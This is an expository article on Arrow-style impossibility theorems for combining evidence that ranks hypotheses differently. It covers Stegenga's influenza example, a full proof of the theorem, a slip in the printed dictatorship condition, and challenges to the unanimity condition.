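# Arrow-style impossibility theorems for combining evidence, and the replies to them

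## Combining evidence that ranks hypotheses differently

Arrow-style impossibility theorems for combining evidence are results in the philosophy of science about rules for turning several rankings into one. An investigator might want such a rule when several methods bear on one question and rank the possible answers differently. The theorems apply the economist Kenneth Arrow's result about voting to evidence. They show that no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of four conditions that each look reasonable. Philosophers have argued since 2011 about how much this should worry scientists. Some reject one of the conditions, and others reply that evidence often supplies more than a ranking.

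The usual example is the spread of influenza. Stegenga (2011), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, gives three rival hypotheses about how the virus passes between people: by direct contact, on large droplets from coughs and sneezes, or on tiny airborne particles that can travel a long way. The evidence comes from outbreak patterns, animal studies, mathematical models and clinical experience, which do not all favour the same route.

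Stegenga's *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009) had already described the disagreement in more detail, but with only two routes of transmission, because it counts droplets as a form of contact. Clinicians tended to believe that influenza spread by contact. Outbreaks almost never showed the wide dispersion expected of an airborne virus, and nurses and doctors rarely caught influenza from patients unless they had given them close care. But after an aeroplane sat on the ground for several hours with an infected passenger aboard, investigators mapped the later infections by seat and took the map as evidence of airborne spread. Mathematical models with reasonable estimates of quantities such as the number of virus particles in a sneeze also made airborne transmission fairly probable. Some of the animal studies supported contact and others supported airborne transmission.

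The bodies of evidence do conflict, but Stegenga does not derive a complete ranking of the three routes from each one, so any particular set of rankings for influenza is an illustration.

### Modes, orderings and rules

A *mode of evidence* is a method or type of test that bears on the hypotheses, such as a technique, a study design or a kind of experiment. Each mode yields a *confirmation ordering*, a ranking of all the hypotheses from best to worst supported, with ties allowed. $H_1 \succeq_i H_2$ means that the evidence from mode $i$ supports $H_1$ at least as well as $H_2$. To be an ordering, this relation must hold between every hypothesis and itself, and in at least one direction between any two hypotheses. It must also be transitive, which is the requirement that causes trouble when modes are combined: if $H_1 \succeq_i H_2$ and $H_2 \succeq_i H_3$, then $H_1 \succeq_i H_3$.

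A *profile* is a list of confirmation orderings, one for each mode. An *amalgamation rule* is a function that turns each admissible profile into one overall ordering of the hypotheses. Stegenga's equivalent term is "amalgamation function", which he first uses for any method of weighing diverse evidence, including Bayesian updating, statistical meta-analysis and consensus conferences in medicine. The theorem covers the much narrower class of rules that take only rankings as input.

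Stegenga leaves open what it means for evidence to rank hypotheses, and shows that three schools of thought about evidence can each supply an answer.

- A likelihoodist looks at how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. Here $H_1 \succeq_i H_2$ if and only if $p(e_i \mid H_1) \ge p(e_i \mid H_2)$, where $e_i$ is the evidence from mode $i$.
- A Bayesian compares how much the evidence raises the probability of each hypothesis, using some preferred measure of the rise. On the simplest measure, the difference, $H_1 \succeq_i H_2$ if and only if $p(H_1 \mid e_i) - p(H_1) \ge p(H_2 \mid e_i) - p(H_2)$.
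- An error statistician asks about the risk of a mistake. $H_1$ ranks above $H_2$ when, given $e_i$, someone who concludes that $H_1$ is true is less likely to be wrong than someone who concludes that $H_2$ is true.

These readings can disagree about the same evidence. Suppose an investigator begins with probabilities of 0.1 for contact, 0.5 for droplets and 0.4 for airborne spread, and an experiment then gives a result that has probability 0.5 if contact is right, 0.4 if droplets are and 0.1 if airborne spread is. The likelihoodist ranks contact first and droplets second. By Bayes' theorem, the new probabilities are about 0.17, 0.69 and 0.14. Contact has gained 0.07 and droplets 0.19, so a Bayesian who uses the difference measure ranks droplets first. (A Bayesian who divides the new probability by the old one, instead of subtracting, always agrees with the likelihoodist.) The theorem holds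 on any of these readings, because it needs only that each mode delivers an ordering. But the profile depends on the chosen account of support as well as on the data, and on the difference measure it also depends on prior probabilities.

### The cycle

Suppose now that three modes rank the routes as follows.

| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | contact | droplet | airborne |
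| Middle | droplet | airborne | contact |
| Worst | airborne | contact | droplet |

The obvious way to combine the three rankings is to compare the hypotheses in pairs and prefer whichever one most modes rank higher. Modes 1 and 3 rank contact above droplet, and modes 1 and 2 rank droplet above airborne, so contact beats droplet and droplet beats airborne, each by two to one. Transitivity then requires contact to beat airborne, but modes 2 and 3 rank airborne above contact. The majority results form a *cycle*, even though each mode's ranking is consistent.

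So whichever route one calls best, two of the three modes rank some other route above it. Stegenga concludes that no rule that uses only these orderings can pick out a best-confirmed hypothesis. That is slightly too strong, since a rule that always follows mode 1 will pick contact, but it is true of any rule that favours no mode and no hypothesis. If we replace contact with droplet, droplet with airborne and airborne with contact in every ranking, mode 1's ranking becomes mode 2's, mode 2's becomes mode 3's and mode 3's becomes mode 1's. We still have the same three rankings, so such a rule has to treat the three routes alike and return a three-way tie. The Borda count, for example, gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, so each route gets six points. A tie is a legitimate ordering, but it goes against a two-to-one majority on every pair of routes.

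The cycle rules out majority voting as an amalgamation rule, because such a rule must always produce an ordering and a cycle is not one. Arrow's theorem answers the question of whether some other rule would do better in general.

The result also depends on how the modes are counted. Suppose mode 1 consists of three animal experiments, each on a different species, which all gave the same ranking. If each experiment counts as a separate mode, there are five modes. Contact then beats droplet by four to one, droplet beats airborne by four to one, and contact beats airborne by three to two. The cycle disappears and contact wins, although no evidence has been added. Stegenga admits that it is surprisingly hard to say where one mode ends and the next begins, and adds, correctly, that the theorem does not depend on the answer. However, the verdict in a particular case may well depend on it. Lehtinen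 (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, objects to the whole approach because anyone who knows the rankings and may choose the modes can easily make a cycle disappear.

### Modes as voters

Condorcet found this cycle in elections in the eighteenth century, and Stegenga's argument rests on matching the two situations piece by piece.

| Voting | Evidence | Influenza |
|---|---|---|
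| Voter | Mode of evidence | The animal experiments |
| Candidate | Hypothesis | Airborne spread |
| Preference for one candidate over another | Support for one hypothesis over another | The experiments favour airborne spread over contact |
| A voter's ranking of the candidates | Confirmation ordering | Airborne, then contact, then droplet |
| Voting rule | Amalgamation rule | A majority vote on each pair of routes |
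| Society's ranking | Overall ordering | A final ranking of the three routes |

The match is mathematically exact, which is all the theorem needs. But conditions that seem fair for voters may not be sensible for modes, and Lehtinen finds several differences between the two cases. The law determines who may vote, whereas an investigator has to judge which modes are relevant enough to include, and so already knows something about how much they are worth. An election collects people's preferences once, while a scientist who dislikes the combined result can re-examine the evidence. Voters have equal votes because they are equal citizens, but there is no similar reason to give a controlled experiment and a clinician's impressions equal weight.

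That last difference counts against majority voting more than against the theorem, because Arrow never assumed that voters have equal influence, only that no single voter always determines the result. The point about relevance is more fundamental, because it suggests that investigators have information about the modes that a profile of rankings leaves out.

### From Arrow to evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the study of such rules to Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, and says that Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black restarted it in the twentieth century. In a 1951 book, Arrow studied voting rules in general instead of one at a time. He required that a rule accept every possible set of rankings, rank one option above another whenever every voter does, rank each pair of options using only the voters' rankings of that pair,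 and never let a single voter determine every result. He proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions.

Philosophers of science came to the problem late, and at first they did not draw on Arrow. Baumann (2005), in *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of ‘Is a Better Theory Than’*, considers three theories and three standards for judging them. Theory A explains more than B, and B more than C; the data support B better than C, and C better than A; C is simpler than A, and A simpler than B. If the standards count equally, C is better than A, A is better than B, and B is better than C. This is Condorcet's cycle, though Baumann's references include neither Condorcet nor Arrow.

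A second example in the same paper has only two standards and takes the size of the differences into account. Theory D explains much more than E and is only slightly more complicated, so D is better, and E is better than F for the same reason. But the two slight differences in complexity add up, making F so much simpler than D that it is better overall. Baumann responds by giving up transitivity. On this view, there is sometimes no best theory, scientists should settle for one that is good enough, and new evidence will probably break the circle before long. Arrow's approach is to keep transitivity and work out what else to give up.

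Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, explicitly applied Arrow's theorem by treating the standards for judging theories as voters. Stegenga (2015), in a reply also titled *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, illustrates the idea with a Ms Accuracy, who prefers Ptolemy's astronomy to that of Eudoxus, and a Mr Simplicity, who prefers Eudoxus's. Stegenga's own theorem, with modes of evidence as the voters, appeared online in 2011 and in print as *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence* (Stegenga 2013).

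Okasha's version has attracted the larger literature. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* lists eight responses from 2014 to 2022, and *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem 2026) proposes that scientists grade theories instead of ranking them. People who work on combining evidence more generally seem less troubled by impossibility theorems. *Synthese* published an issue on combining evidence in 2019. Its introduction, *Evidence Amalgamation in the Sciences* (Fletcher, Landes and Poellinger 2018), sorts the thirteen papers under six themes, such as meta-analysis and causal inference, but impossibility theorems are not among them. The introduction singles out one paper that draws on voting theory, but that paper is about whether varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly.

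### Too many rules, or none

Okasha's target was a thesis of the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn (1977) lists five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argues that scientists share these standards but can still disagree without anyone making a mistake. One reason is that the standards are imprecise. Copernicus's astronomy needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy's needed two, but predicting a planet's position took about as much work in either system, so it is unclear which was simpler. The other reason is that the standards conflict. A stationary earth fitted the accepted physics of falling stones and water pumps, which favoured Ptolemy, while the number of circles favoured Copernicus.

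Okasha sets the imprecision aside, since one can always split a vague standard into two clear ones, and concentrates on the conflict between standards. Kuhn held that there is no unique algorithm for choosing between theories, meaning that there are many, because each scientist may weight the five standards differently and no weighting is the correct one. The Arrow-style thesis is that there is no acceptable algorithm at all. Both views deny that rationality determines a single choice, but the remedies differ. If there are too many acceptable rules, one can look for further conditions to narrow the field, or accept that two rational scientists may use different rules. If there are none, neither remedy helps, and adding conditions could only make the problem worse.

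Arrow's result needs at least three options, whereas Kuhn's examples are contests between two theories, such as oxygen and phlogiston. With only two options, a majority vote cannot produce a cycle. This difference might reconcile Kuhn with Arrow, but Okasha replies that much of science involves more than two options. Climate researchers, for instance, compare many models. The influenza case supports this reply, and it also shows that the number of options can depend on how one describes them, since there are two routes if droplets count as contact and three if they do not.

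Kuhn's weights don't help either if a scientist has only rankings. In the cycle, two modes stand against one on each pair of routes. If the modes get unequal votes but each has less than half the total weight, the two still outvote the one and the cycle remains. If one mode has more than half, it wins every vote and the others have no effect. So a scientist who trades the modes off against each other, and still reaches a consistent ranking that no single mode dictates, must be using more than each mode's ordering of each pair.

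## The impossibility theorem and its proof

Arrow's four conditions apply to evidence when modes replace voters, and Stegenga states each one both informally and as a formula.

### The four conditions

An amalgamation rule should agree with the modes when they all agree. It should compare two hypotheses using only the modes' rankings of those two. It should not let one mode overrule the rest every time, and it should always produce an ordering.

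Mode $i$ ranks $H_1$ strictly above $H_2$, written $H_1 \succ_i H_2$, when $H_1 \succeq_i H_2$ holds and $H_2 \succeq_i H_1$ does not. If both hold, mode $i$ ranks the two hypotheses equally. Without a subscript, $\succeq$ and $\succ$ stand for the overall ordering that the rule produces.

- *Unanimity.* For every profile and every pair of hypotheses, if $H_1 \succ_i H_2$ for every mode $i$, then $H_1 \succ H_2$.
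- *Independence.* Take any pair of hypotheses and any two profiles. If each mode ranks the pair the same way in both profiles ($H_1$ higher, $H_2$ higher, or a tie), then the overall ordering also ranks the pair the same way in both.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no mode $d$ such that, for every profile and every pair of hypotheses, $H_1 \succ_d H_2$ implies $H_1 \succ H_2$.
- *Ordered output.* For every profile, the rule produces a relation $\succeq$ that is reflexive, transitive and connected.

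Unanimity applies only when every mode has a strict ranking. If three modes rank contact above droplet and a fourth ranks the two equally, unanimity does not constrain how the combined ranking orders them.

Independence links the rule's outputs for different profiles. In the influenza cycle, mode 1 ranks contact above airborne, and modes 2 and 3 rank airborne above contact. Suppose the three orderings were instead droplet–contact–airborne, airborne–contact–droplet and droplet–airborne–contact. Droplet has moved in each ordering, but each mode still ranks contact and airborne as it did before. The rule must therefore rank contact and airborne as it did in the original case.

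Ordered output combines two conditions. The rule must give an answer for every logically possible profile (unrestricted domain), and that answer must be an ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists these separately and so counts five conditions, but their combined content is the same. It also illustrates how much unrestricted domain requires. Three hypotheses can be ordered in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three modes can produce $13^3 = 2{,}197$ profiles. An amalgamation rule for this small problem is in effect a table with 2,197 rows and an overall ordering in each.

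### The theorem

If there are at least two modes of evidence and at least three hypotheses, no amalgamation rule satisfies all of unanimity, independence, non-dictatorship and ordered output. Equivalently, every rule that satisfies unanimity, independence and ordered output has a dictator.

Requiring at least two modes only excludes a trivial case, since unanimity makes a lone mode a dictator. The requirement of at least three hypotheses matters a great deal, and the proof uses it at several points.

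All four conditions are necessary for the theorem, because for each one there is a rule that breaks it and satisfies the other three. With three modes, majority voting on each pair breaks only ordered output. The Borda count breaks only independence. A rule that always follows mode 1 breaks only non-dictatorship. A rule that ranks contact first, droplet second and airborne third regardless of the evidence breaks only unanimity.

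*A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (Arrow, 1950) uses slightly different conditions, deriving unanimity from independence and two others instead of assuming it. The first is that an option which rises in some people's rankings, while nothing else changes, must not fall in society's. The second is that no comparison between two options may be fixed regardless of what people prefer. The paper writes out the proof only for two people and three options. The proof below covers any finite number of modes and any finite set of at least three hypotheses.

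### The proof

Stegenga adapts the first proof in Geanakoplos's *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2005). The plan is to assume unanimity, independence and ordered output, and then show that there is a dictator. A hypothesis is *top* in an ordering if it ranks strictly above all the others, *bottom* if it ranks strictly below them all, and *extreme* if it is either.

*Step 1. If a hypothesis is extreme in every mode's ordering, it is extreme in the overall ordering.*

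Step 1 is surprising because it rules out a natural compromise. Droplet can't be placed somewhere in the middle, even if half the modes put it first and the other half put it last.

Suppose that $H$ is extreme for every mode but not overall. Then some hypothesis $H_1$ ranks at least as high as $H$ overall, and $H$ ranks at least as high as some hypothesis $H_2$. With three or more hypotheses, one can always choose $H_1$ and $H_2$ to be different. By transitivity, $H_1 \succeq H_2$.

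We now change the profile by moving $H_2$ just above $H_1$ in every mode's ordering that does not already rank it higher. Because $H$ sits at one end of each ordering, this never moves $H_2$ past $H$, so each mode ranks $H$ against $H_1$ and against $H_2$ as before. By independence, $H_1 \succeq H$ and $H \succeq H_2$ still hold overall, so $H_1 \succeq H_2$ does too. But every mode now ranks $H_2$ above $H_1$, so unanimity requires $H_2 \succ H_1$, which contradicts $H_1 \succeq H_2$.

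The Borda count shows how the compromise violates independence. Suppose mode 1 ranks droplet first, contact second and airborne third, and mode 2 ranks contact first, airborne second and droplet third. If first, second and third place earn three, two and one points, contact gets 5, droplet 4 and airborne 3, so droplet does land in the middle. If airborne and contact swap places in both rankings, airborne gets 5, droplet 4 and contact 3. Contact has fallen from above droplet to below it, although neither mode has changed its ranking of the two.

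*Step 2. Each hypothesis has a pivotal mode.*

Number the modes from 1 to $n$ in any order, and choose a hypothesis $H$. Begin with a profile in which every mode ranks $H$ at the bottom. By unanimity, $H$ is at the bottom of the overall ordering. Then move $H$ from bottom to top in one mode's ordering at a time, from mode 1 to mode $n$, without changing the order of the other hypotheses. Once every mode ranks $H$ at the top, $H$ is at the top of the overall ordering, again by unanimity.

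At every stage $H$ is extreme for each mode, so by Step 1 it is extreme overall. It must therefore jump from the bottom of the overall ordering to the top when a single mode changes. That mode, $i$, is the *pivotal mode* for $H$. Profile I is the profile just before mode $i$ changes, and profile II is the one just after.

The jump would come at the same mode if the other hypotheses had started in a different order. By independence, whether $H$ ranks above another hypothesis overall depends only on which modes rank $H$ above it, and those are the modes that have already changed.

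*Step 3. The pivotal mode for $H$ dictates the ranking of every pair that does not include $H$.*

Take two other hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and any profile in which mode $i$ ranks $H_1$ above $H_2$ and the other modes rank the two in any way. We want to show that $H_1$ ranks above $H_2$ overall.

By independence, the position of $H$ has no effect on the overall ranking of $H_1$ and $H_2$, so we can put $H$ anywhere. We get profile III by putting $H$ at the top for every mode before $i$, at the bottom for every mode after $i$, and between $H_1$ and $H_2$ in mode $i$'s own ordering.

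| | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes before $i$ | $H$ top | $H$ top | $H$ top |
| Mode $i$ | $H$ bottom | $H$ top | $H_1 \succ_i H \succ_i H_2$ |
| Modes after $i$ | $H$ bottom | $H$ bottom | $H$ bottom |
| Overall | $H$ bottom | $H$ top | $H_1 \succ H \succ H_2$ |

The last entry follows from the other two in its row. In profile III, the modes before $i$ rank $H$ above $H_1$, while mode $i$ and the later modes rank $H_1$ above $H$. Every mode ranks this pair as it does in profile I, where $H$ is bottom overall, so by independence $H_1 \succ H$. The modes up to and including $i$ rank $H$ above $H_2$, and the later modes rank $H_2$ above $H$. These rankings match profile II, where $H$ is top overall, so by independence $H \succ H_2$. Transitivity then gives $H_1 \succ H_2$.

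None of this used the other modes' rankings of $H_1$ and $H_2$, so the result would have been the same even if they had all ranked $H_2$ higher.

Majority voting with three modes illustrates this construction. Whichever mode changes second is pivotal, because that change gives $H$ its majority. Let $H$ be droplet, $H_1$ contact and $H_2$ airborne, and suppose that modes 1 and 3 both rank airborne above contact. Profile III is then droplet–airborne–contact for mode 1, contact–droplet–airborne for mode 2 and airborne–contact–droplet for mode 3. These are the three rankings of the influenza cycle, with modes 1 and 2 exchanged. Majority voting ranks contact above droplet and droplet above airborne, as in the table, but it also ranks airborne above contact, which completes the cycle. A rule that must return an ordering cannot return a cycle, so it has to rank contact above airborne, as mode 2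 does, even though the other two modes rank airborne higher.

*Step 4. The pivotal modes are all the same mode.*

Step 3 leaves open the possibility that different modes dictate different pairs. Write $d(H)$ for the mode that dictates every pair without $H$, and suppose that $d(H)$ and $d(H')$ are different modes for some hypotheses $H$ and $H'$. Choose a third hypothesis $H''$, and consider a profile in which

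- $d(H)$ ranks $H'$ above $H''$,
- $d(H')$ ranks $H''$ above $H$, and
- $d(H'')$ ranks $H$ above $H'$.

Such a profile exists because the three rankings are divided among at least two modes. A single mode could not hold all three, since they form a cycle, but any two of them are consistent. Each ranking comes from the mode that dictates that pair, so the overall ordering puts $H'$ above $H''$, $H''$ above $H$, and $H$ above $H'$, which violates ordered output.

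So one mode is pivotal for every hypothesis. For any pair of hypotheses, there is a third hypothesis outside it, and since the mode is pivotal for that third hypothesis, it dictates the pair by Step 3. The mode therefore dictates every pair, so it is a dictator, which completes the proof.

Geanakoplos finishes differently. Let $i$ be the pivotal mode for $H$, and consider the pair of $H$ and another hypothesis $H_1$. The pivotal mode for any third hypothesis dictates this pair. Between profile I and profile II, the overall ranking of $H$ and $H_1$ reverses, and only mode $i$ changes its ordering. If some other mode dictated the pair, the overall ranking would not have changed, so the dictator must be mode $i$. This version avoids the second cycle and shows more directly where the dictator's power comes from.

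### A slip in the printed version

Stegenga's informal wording of non-dictatorship, that no mode "always trumps all other modes", agrees with the condition stated above, but the formal version in his appendix is weaker. It requires only that there be no mode $i$ whose ordering $\succeq_i$ equals the overall ordering, ties included, in every profile. It therefore permits a mode whose strict rankings always prevail, as long as the rule sometimes breaks that mode's ties.

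With that condition, the theorem is false. One counterexample is a serial dictatorship, which follows mode 1 and uses mode 2 only to break mode 1's ties. If mode 1 ranks airborne first and ties the other two routes, and mode 2 ranks contact first, droplet second and airborne third, then the overall ordering is airborne, contact, droplet. Neither mode has this ordering, so the rule does not reproduce either mode exactly in every profile, and it satisfies the condition as printed.

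The rule also meets the other three conditions. If every mode ranks $H_1$ above $H_2$, then mode 1 does, and so does the overall ordering. The overall ranking of a pair depends only on how modes 1 and 2 rank that pair. The result is always an ordering because the rule sorts hypotheses by their place in mode 1's ranking and breaks ties by their place in mode 2's, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second.

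The printed condition permits a serial dictatorship, which might be defended because it gives the other modes a role. It also permits a rule that follows mode 1 and breaks its ties alphabetically, ignoring every other mode. This rule passes because mode 1 sometimes has ties and the overall ordering never does.

Okasha draws a distinction that is missing from the appendix. A *dictator* is a criterion whose strict rankings always become the overall ranking. A *strong dictator* is one whose weak rankings do so as well, so its ties also become overall ties. Okasha points out that a serial dictatorship, which has a dictator but no strong dictator, satisfies Arrow's other conditions. The printed formula rules out only strong dictators, while Arrow's condition rules out all dictators. In the 1950 paper, Arrow defined dictatorship by strict preferences alone and remarked that an indifferent dictator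 would presumably leave the choice to other people.

Replacing the formula in the appendix with Arrow's makes the theorem true and requires no change to the proof. Step 3 starts from a strict ranking by mode $i$ and derives a strict overall ranking. It does not cover the case where mode $i$ ties two hypotheses, so it shows that there is a dictator but not that there is a strong one.

The slip is easy to overlook because it makes no difference when no mode has ties. A dictator that ranks every pair strictly settles every pair, so the overall ordering matches its own. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, considers only rankings without ties and can therefore define a dictator as an individual whose ranking society always reproduces. Stegenga explicitly allows ties, so he needs the other definition.

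Ties cause a similar difficulty for independence. Okasha's symbolic statement applies to two profiles whenever, for each criterion, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ in one profile if and only if it is in the other. A criterion that ties $x$ and $y$ in one profile and ranks $x$ strictly higher in the other passes this test, although its ranking of the pair has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have mistakenly stated Arrow's condition this way, and that this version is more demanding.

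A serial dictatorship violates the more demanding version. Suppose mode 2 ranks droplet above contact. If mode 1 ties them, droplet ranks higher overall, and if mode 1 ranks contact higher, contact ranks higher overall. In both cases mode 1 ranks contact at least as high as droplet and mode 2 does not, so the more demanding condition requires the same answer on whether contact ranks at least as high overall, but the answers differ. Okasha's claim about serial dictatorships is therefore right for the standard condition, which Stegenga states, and wrong for Okasha's own formula.

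The two slips would cancel out. Under the more demanding condition, when we ask whether $x$ is at least as good as $y$, we must treat a dictator that ties them like one that ranks $x$ higher. So $x$ must rank at least as high as $y$ overall. By the same argument, $y$ must rank at least as high as $x$, so the overall ordering ties them too. Every dictator would then be a strong dictator, and Stegenga's printed theorem would be correct, but it would assume a stronger independence condition than Arrow needed.

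### What the theorem leaves open

With two hypotheses and at least two modes, there is no impossibility, because majority voting satisfies all four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem* gives a definition that allows for ties: $H_1$ ranks at least as high as $H_2$ overall if the number of modes that rank $H_1$ at least as high as $H_2$ is at least the number that rank $H_2$ at least as high as $H_1$. If every mode ranks $H_1$ higher, $H_1$ wins. There is no third hypothesis to influence the result, and a relation between two hypotheses cannot form a cycle. No mode is a dictator, because a mode that disagrees with all the others is outvoted or, if there are only two modes, the result is a tie.

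The proof fails at Step 1 in this case. If one mode ranks $H$ first and the other ranks it last, majority voting ties $H$ with the only other hypothesis, so $H$ is neither top nor bottom. The argument that rules out this outcome requires two other hypotheses, one on either side of $H$, and here there is only one.

An investigator who asks only whether influenza is mainly airborne or mainly spread by contact therefore avoids the problem. This does not mean that an investigator can handle three hypotheses by comparing them two at a time. Each comparison raises no problem by itself, but majority voting on pairs is the rule that produced the cycle.

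The theorem excludes any single rule that meets the conditions across all profiles, but individual profiles can still be easy to deal with, even with three hypotheses. If all the modes have the same ordering, the answer is obvious. With three modes and no ties, each mode has one of six orderings, which makes $6^3 = 216$ profiles. Majority voting produces a cycle in only 12 of them, where the modes have three different orderings that are rotations of one another. It gives a consistent ordering in the other 204. These are counts of logical possibilities, so they do not measure how often scientific evidence produces a cycle.

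D’Antoni's proof brings this out by looking for the profile that defeats each rule. With three modes, three hypotheses and no ties, there are $6^{216}$ conceivable rules, a number with 169 digits. Unanimity and independence, together with a first use of transitivity, reduce them to eight. All eight follow the modes when they agree, and treat every pair of hypotheses alike. They differ in what they do with a disagreement:

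- three of them follow one particular mode, and these are the dictatorships;
- one follows the majority;
- one follows the minority;
- three go against one particular mode.

Each of the five non-dictatorial rules produces a cycle in some profile. Majority voting produces the influenza cycle, and the minority rule produces the same cycle in reverse from the same profile. The rule that goes against mode 1 produces no cycle there. Mode 1's ordering is contact, droplet, airborne, and since the modes are not unanimous about any pair, the rule reverses it to airborne, droplet, contact.

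This rule fails on a different profile. Let mode 1 rank the routes airborne–droplet–contact, mode 2 droplet–airborne–contact and mode 3 airborne–contact–droplet. Going against mode 1, the rule puts contact above droplet and droplet above airborne, but it must also put airborne above contact because all three modes do, and this creates a cycle. Majority voting returns mode 1's ordering on the same profile. So whether a profile causes a failure depends on the rule, and D'Antoni proves that, with any larger number of modes too, every rule of this kind that is not a dictatorship fails on at least one profile.

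A rule can avoid dictatorship if it doesn't have to produce an ordering and only strict rankings have to be transitive. Contact may then tie with airborne, and airborne with droplet, even though contact ranks above droplet. This allows a rule that leaves a pair tied whenever any mode dissents. If mode 1 ranks the routes contact–droplet–airborne and mode 2 ranks them airborne–contact–droplet, the rule puts contact above droplet, because both modes do, and ties airborne with both. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved, as the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, that the only rules this relaxation makes available are oligarchies, in which the members of some group prevail when they all agree, and each can block any strict ranking that goes against their own. Applied to evidence, this means that either some modes have a veto and others have none, or every mode has one. If every mode has a veto,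 one weak experiment is enough to prevent a verdict.

Asking only for the best hypothesis, without ranking the rest, does not help much either. Okasha considers this option because philosophers often describe theory choice as deciding which theory to accept. Picking a winner from any set of theories is easier than ranking them all, but results like Arrow's still apply if the choices from different sets must be consistent with each other in certain reasonable ways. Okasha therefore finds the option unpromising.

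Stegenga calls the theorem a "no-go theorem" that is useful for directing attention to whether its conditions are plausible, and he warns against reading it too pessimistically. The theorem applies only where all its conditions hold. In his view, non-dictatorship and unrestricted domain are requirements of rationality, whereas unanimity and independence are generally desirable but have exceptions. He defends the restriction to rankings by arguing that nothing more precise is available in much of science. He thinks the conditions often, but not always, hold in empirical science, and he leaves a full defence of that claim for other work.

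## Unanimity and non-dictatorship

Unanimity seems the safest of the four conditions. If every mode ranks one hypothesis above another, it is hard to see what could justify ranking them the other way. Stegenga illustrates this with three hypotheses about the global climate (it is warming, stable or cooling) and three measurements: Atlantic temperature, Arctic ice mass and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. If all three measurements support warming most and cooling least, an amalgamation rule that returned any other order would seem wrong.

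The example is based on *robustness*, the intuition that a hypothesis gains extra support when techniques with different background assumptions all favour it. The standard case is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. As Stegenga recounts, experiments on Brownian motion, alpha decay, X-ray diffraction, blackbody radiation and electrochemistry give consistent values for it. This agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist.

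Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, use the case of the mesosome to warn that robust evidence can mislead. Biologists reported this structure inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. They had seen it with electron and light microscopes, in cells preserved in several ways, and in living bacteria with a special stain. Most scientists later concluded that it was an artefact. Stegenga takes such episodes as a reason for modesty about unanimity, but they are not counterexamples to it, because unanimity is about which hypothesis the evidence supports better, and evidence can support a false hypothesis. A counterexample needs every mode to favour $H_1$ while the evidence as a whole favours $H_2$.

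### The two doctors

Stegenga does give such a case. A hospital's chief of medicine wants to know whether a patient will live for more than a week. Dr Blue reports giving the patient drug X, and Dr Green reports giving drug Y. Each drug helps in such cases, so either report alone makes survival more likely. But the chief knows that X and Y together do lethal damage to the kidneys, so on hearing both reports the chief should expect the patient to die. Survival ranks above death on each mode of evidence, but below it in the correct overall ordering.

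In a footnote, Stegenga wonders whether this violates unanimity, since the chief presumably learned about the interaction from a third mode of evidence. If we count that knowledge as a mode, the case no longer violates unanimity, which applies only when every mode has a strict ranking. The third mode, taken alone, ranks survival and death equally, because the fact that two drugs are lethal in combination has no bearing on this patient's chances unless there is reason to think the patient was given both.

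Counting a third mode saves unanimity, but the difficulty remains. To get the case of the two doctors right, the rule now has to put death above survival when two modes favour survival and the third is neutral. Since it takes only rankings as input, it must do the same whenever the rankings have this pattern. It will therefore be wrong in the ordinary case, where two drugs help and the third mode shows that they do not interact.

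### Why separate verdicts are not enough

The problem does not depend on drugs or on anything causal. Suppose that two tests can each give a certain result, with these probabilities:

| | If $H_1$ is true | If $H_2$ is true |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second result | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Both results | 0.05 | 0.3 |

Each result alone favours $H_1$ by five to four, but both together favour $H_2$ by 0.3 to 0.05, or six to one. This is because exactly one of the results occurs 90% of the time under $H_1$, while under $H_2$ they tend to occur together or not at all. An investigator who begins with even odds should give $H_1$ a probability of 56% after seeing either result alone, but only 14% after seeing both.

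An investigator who knows the first two rows exactly and nothing about the third cannot determine the ratio for both results together. The probability of both could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5 under $H_1$ and anywhere from 0 to 0.4 under $H_2$, so any ratio is possible. The natural step of multiplying the two ratios gives 25 to 16 in favour of $H_1$. This is correct if the results are independent under each hypothesis, because both then occur with probability 0.25 under $H_1$ and 0.16 under $H_2$. In the table, however, the first two rows are the same but the ratio for both results is six to one in favour of $H_2$.

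So when modes are dependent, their separate verdicts do not determine the right answer, whether those verdicts are rankings or exact probabilities. They leave out how the modes' results depend on one another.

Philosophers knew about such reversals long before anyone applied Arrow's theorem to evidence. Salmon's *Confirmation and Relevance* retells Rudolf Carnap's example of a chess tournament. Ten players, five men and five women, have equal chances of winning. Three of the five local players are men, and so are three of the five juniors. But of the three players who are both local and junior, only one is a man. If we learn only that a local player won, the probability that a man won rises from 1/2 to 3/5, and the same happens if we learn only that a junior won. If we learn both, it falls to 1/3. Both reports are accurate, so the reversal isn't due to unreliable evidence. The list of entrants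 has the same role as the drug interaction, and it too is neutral on its own, because it contains as many women as men.

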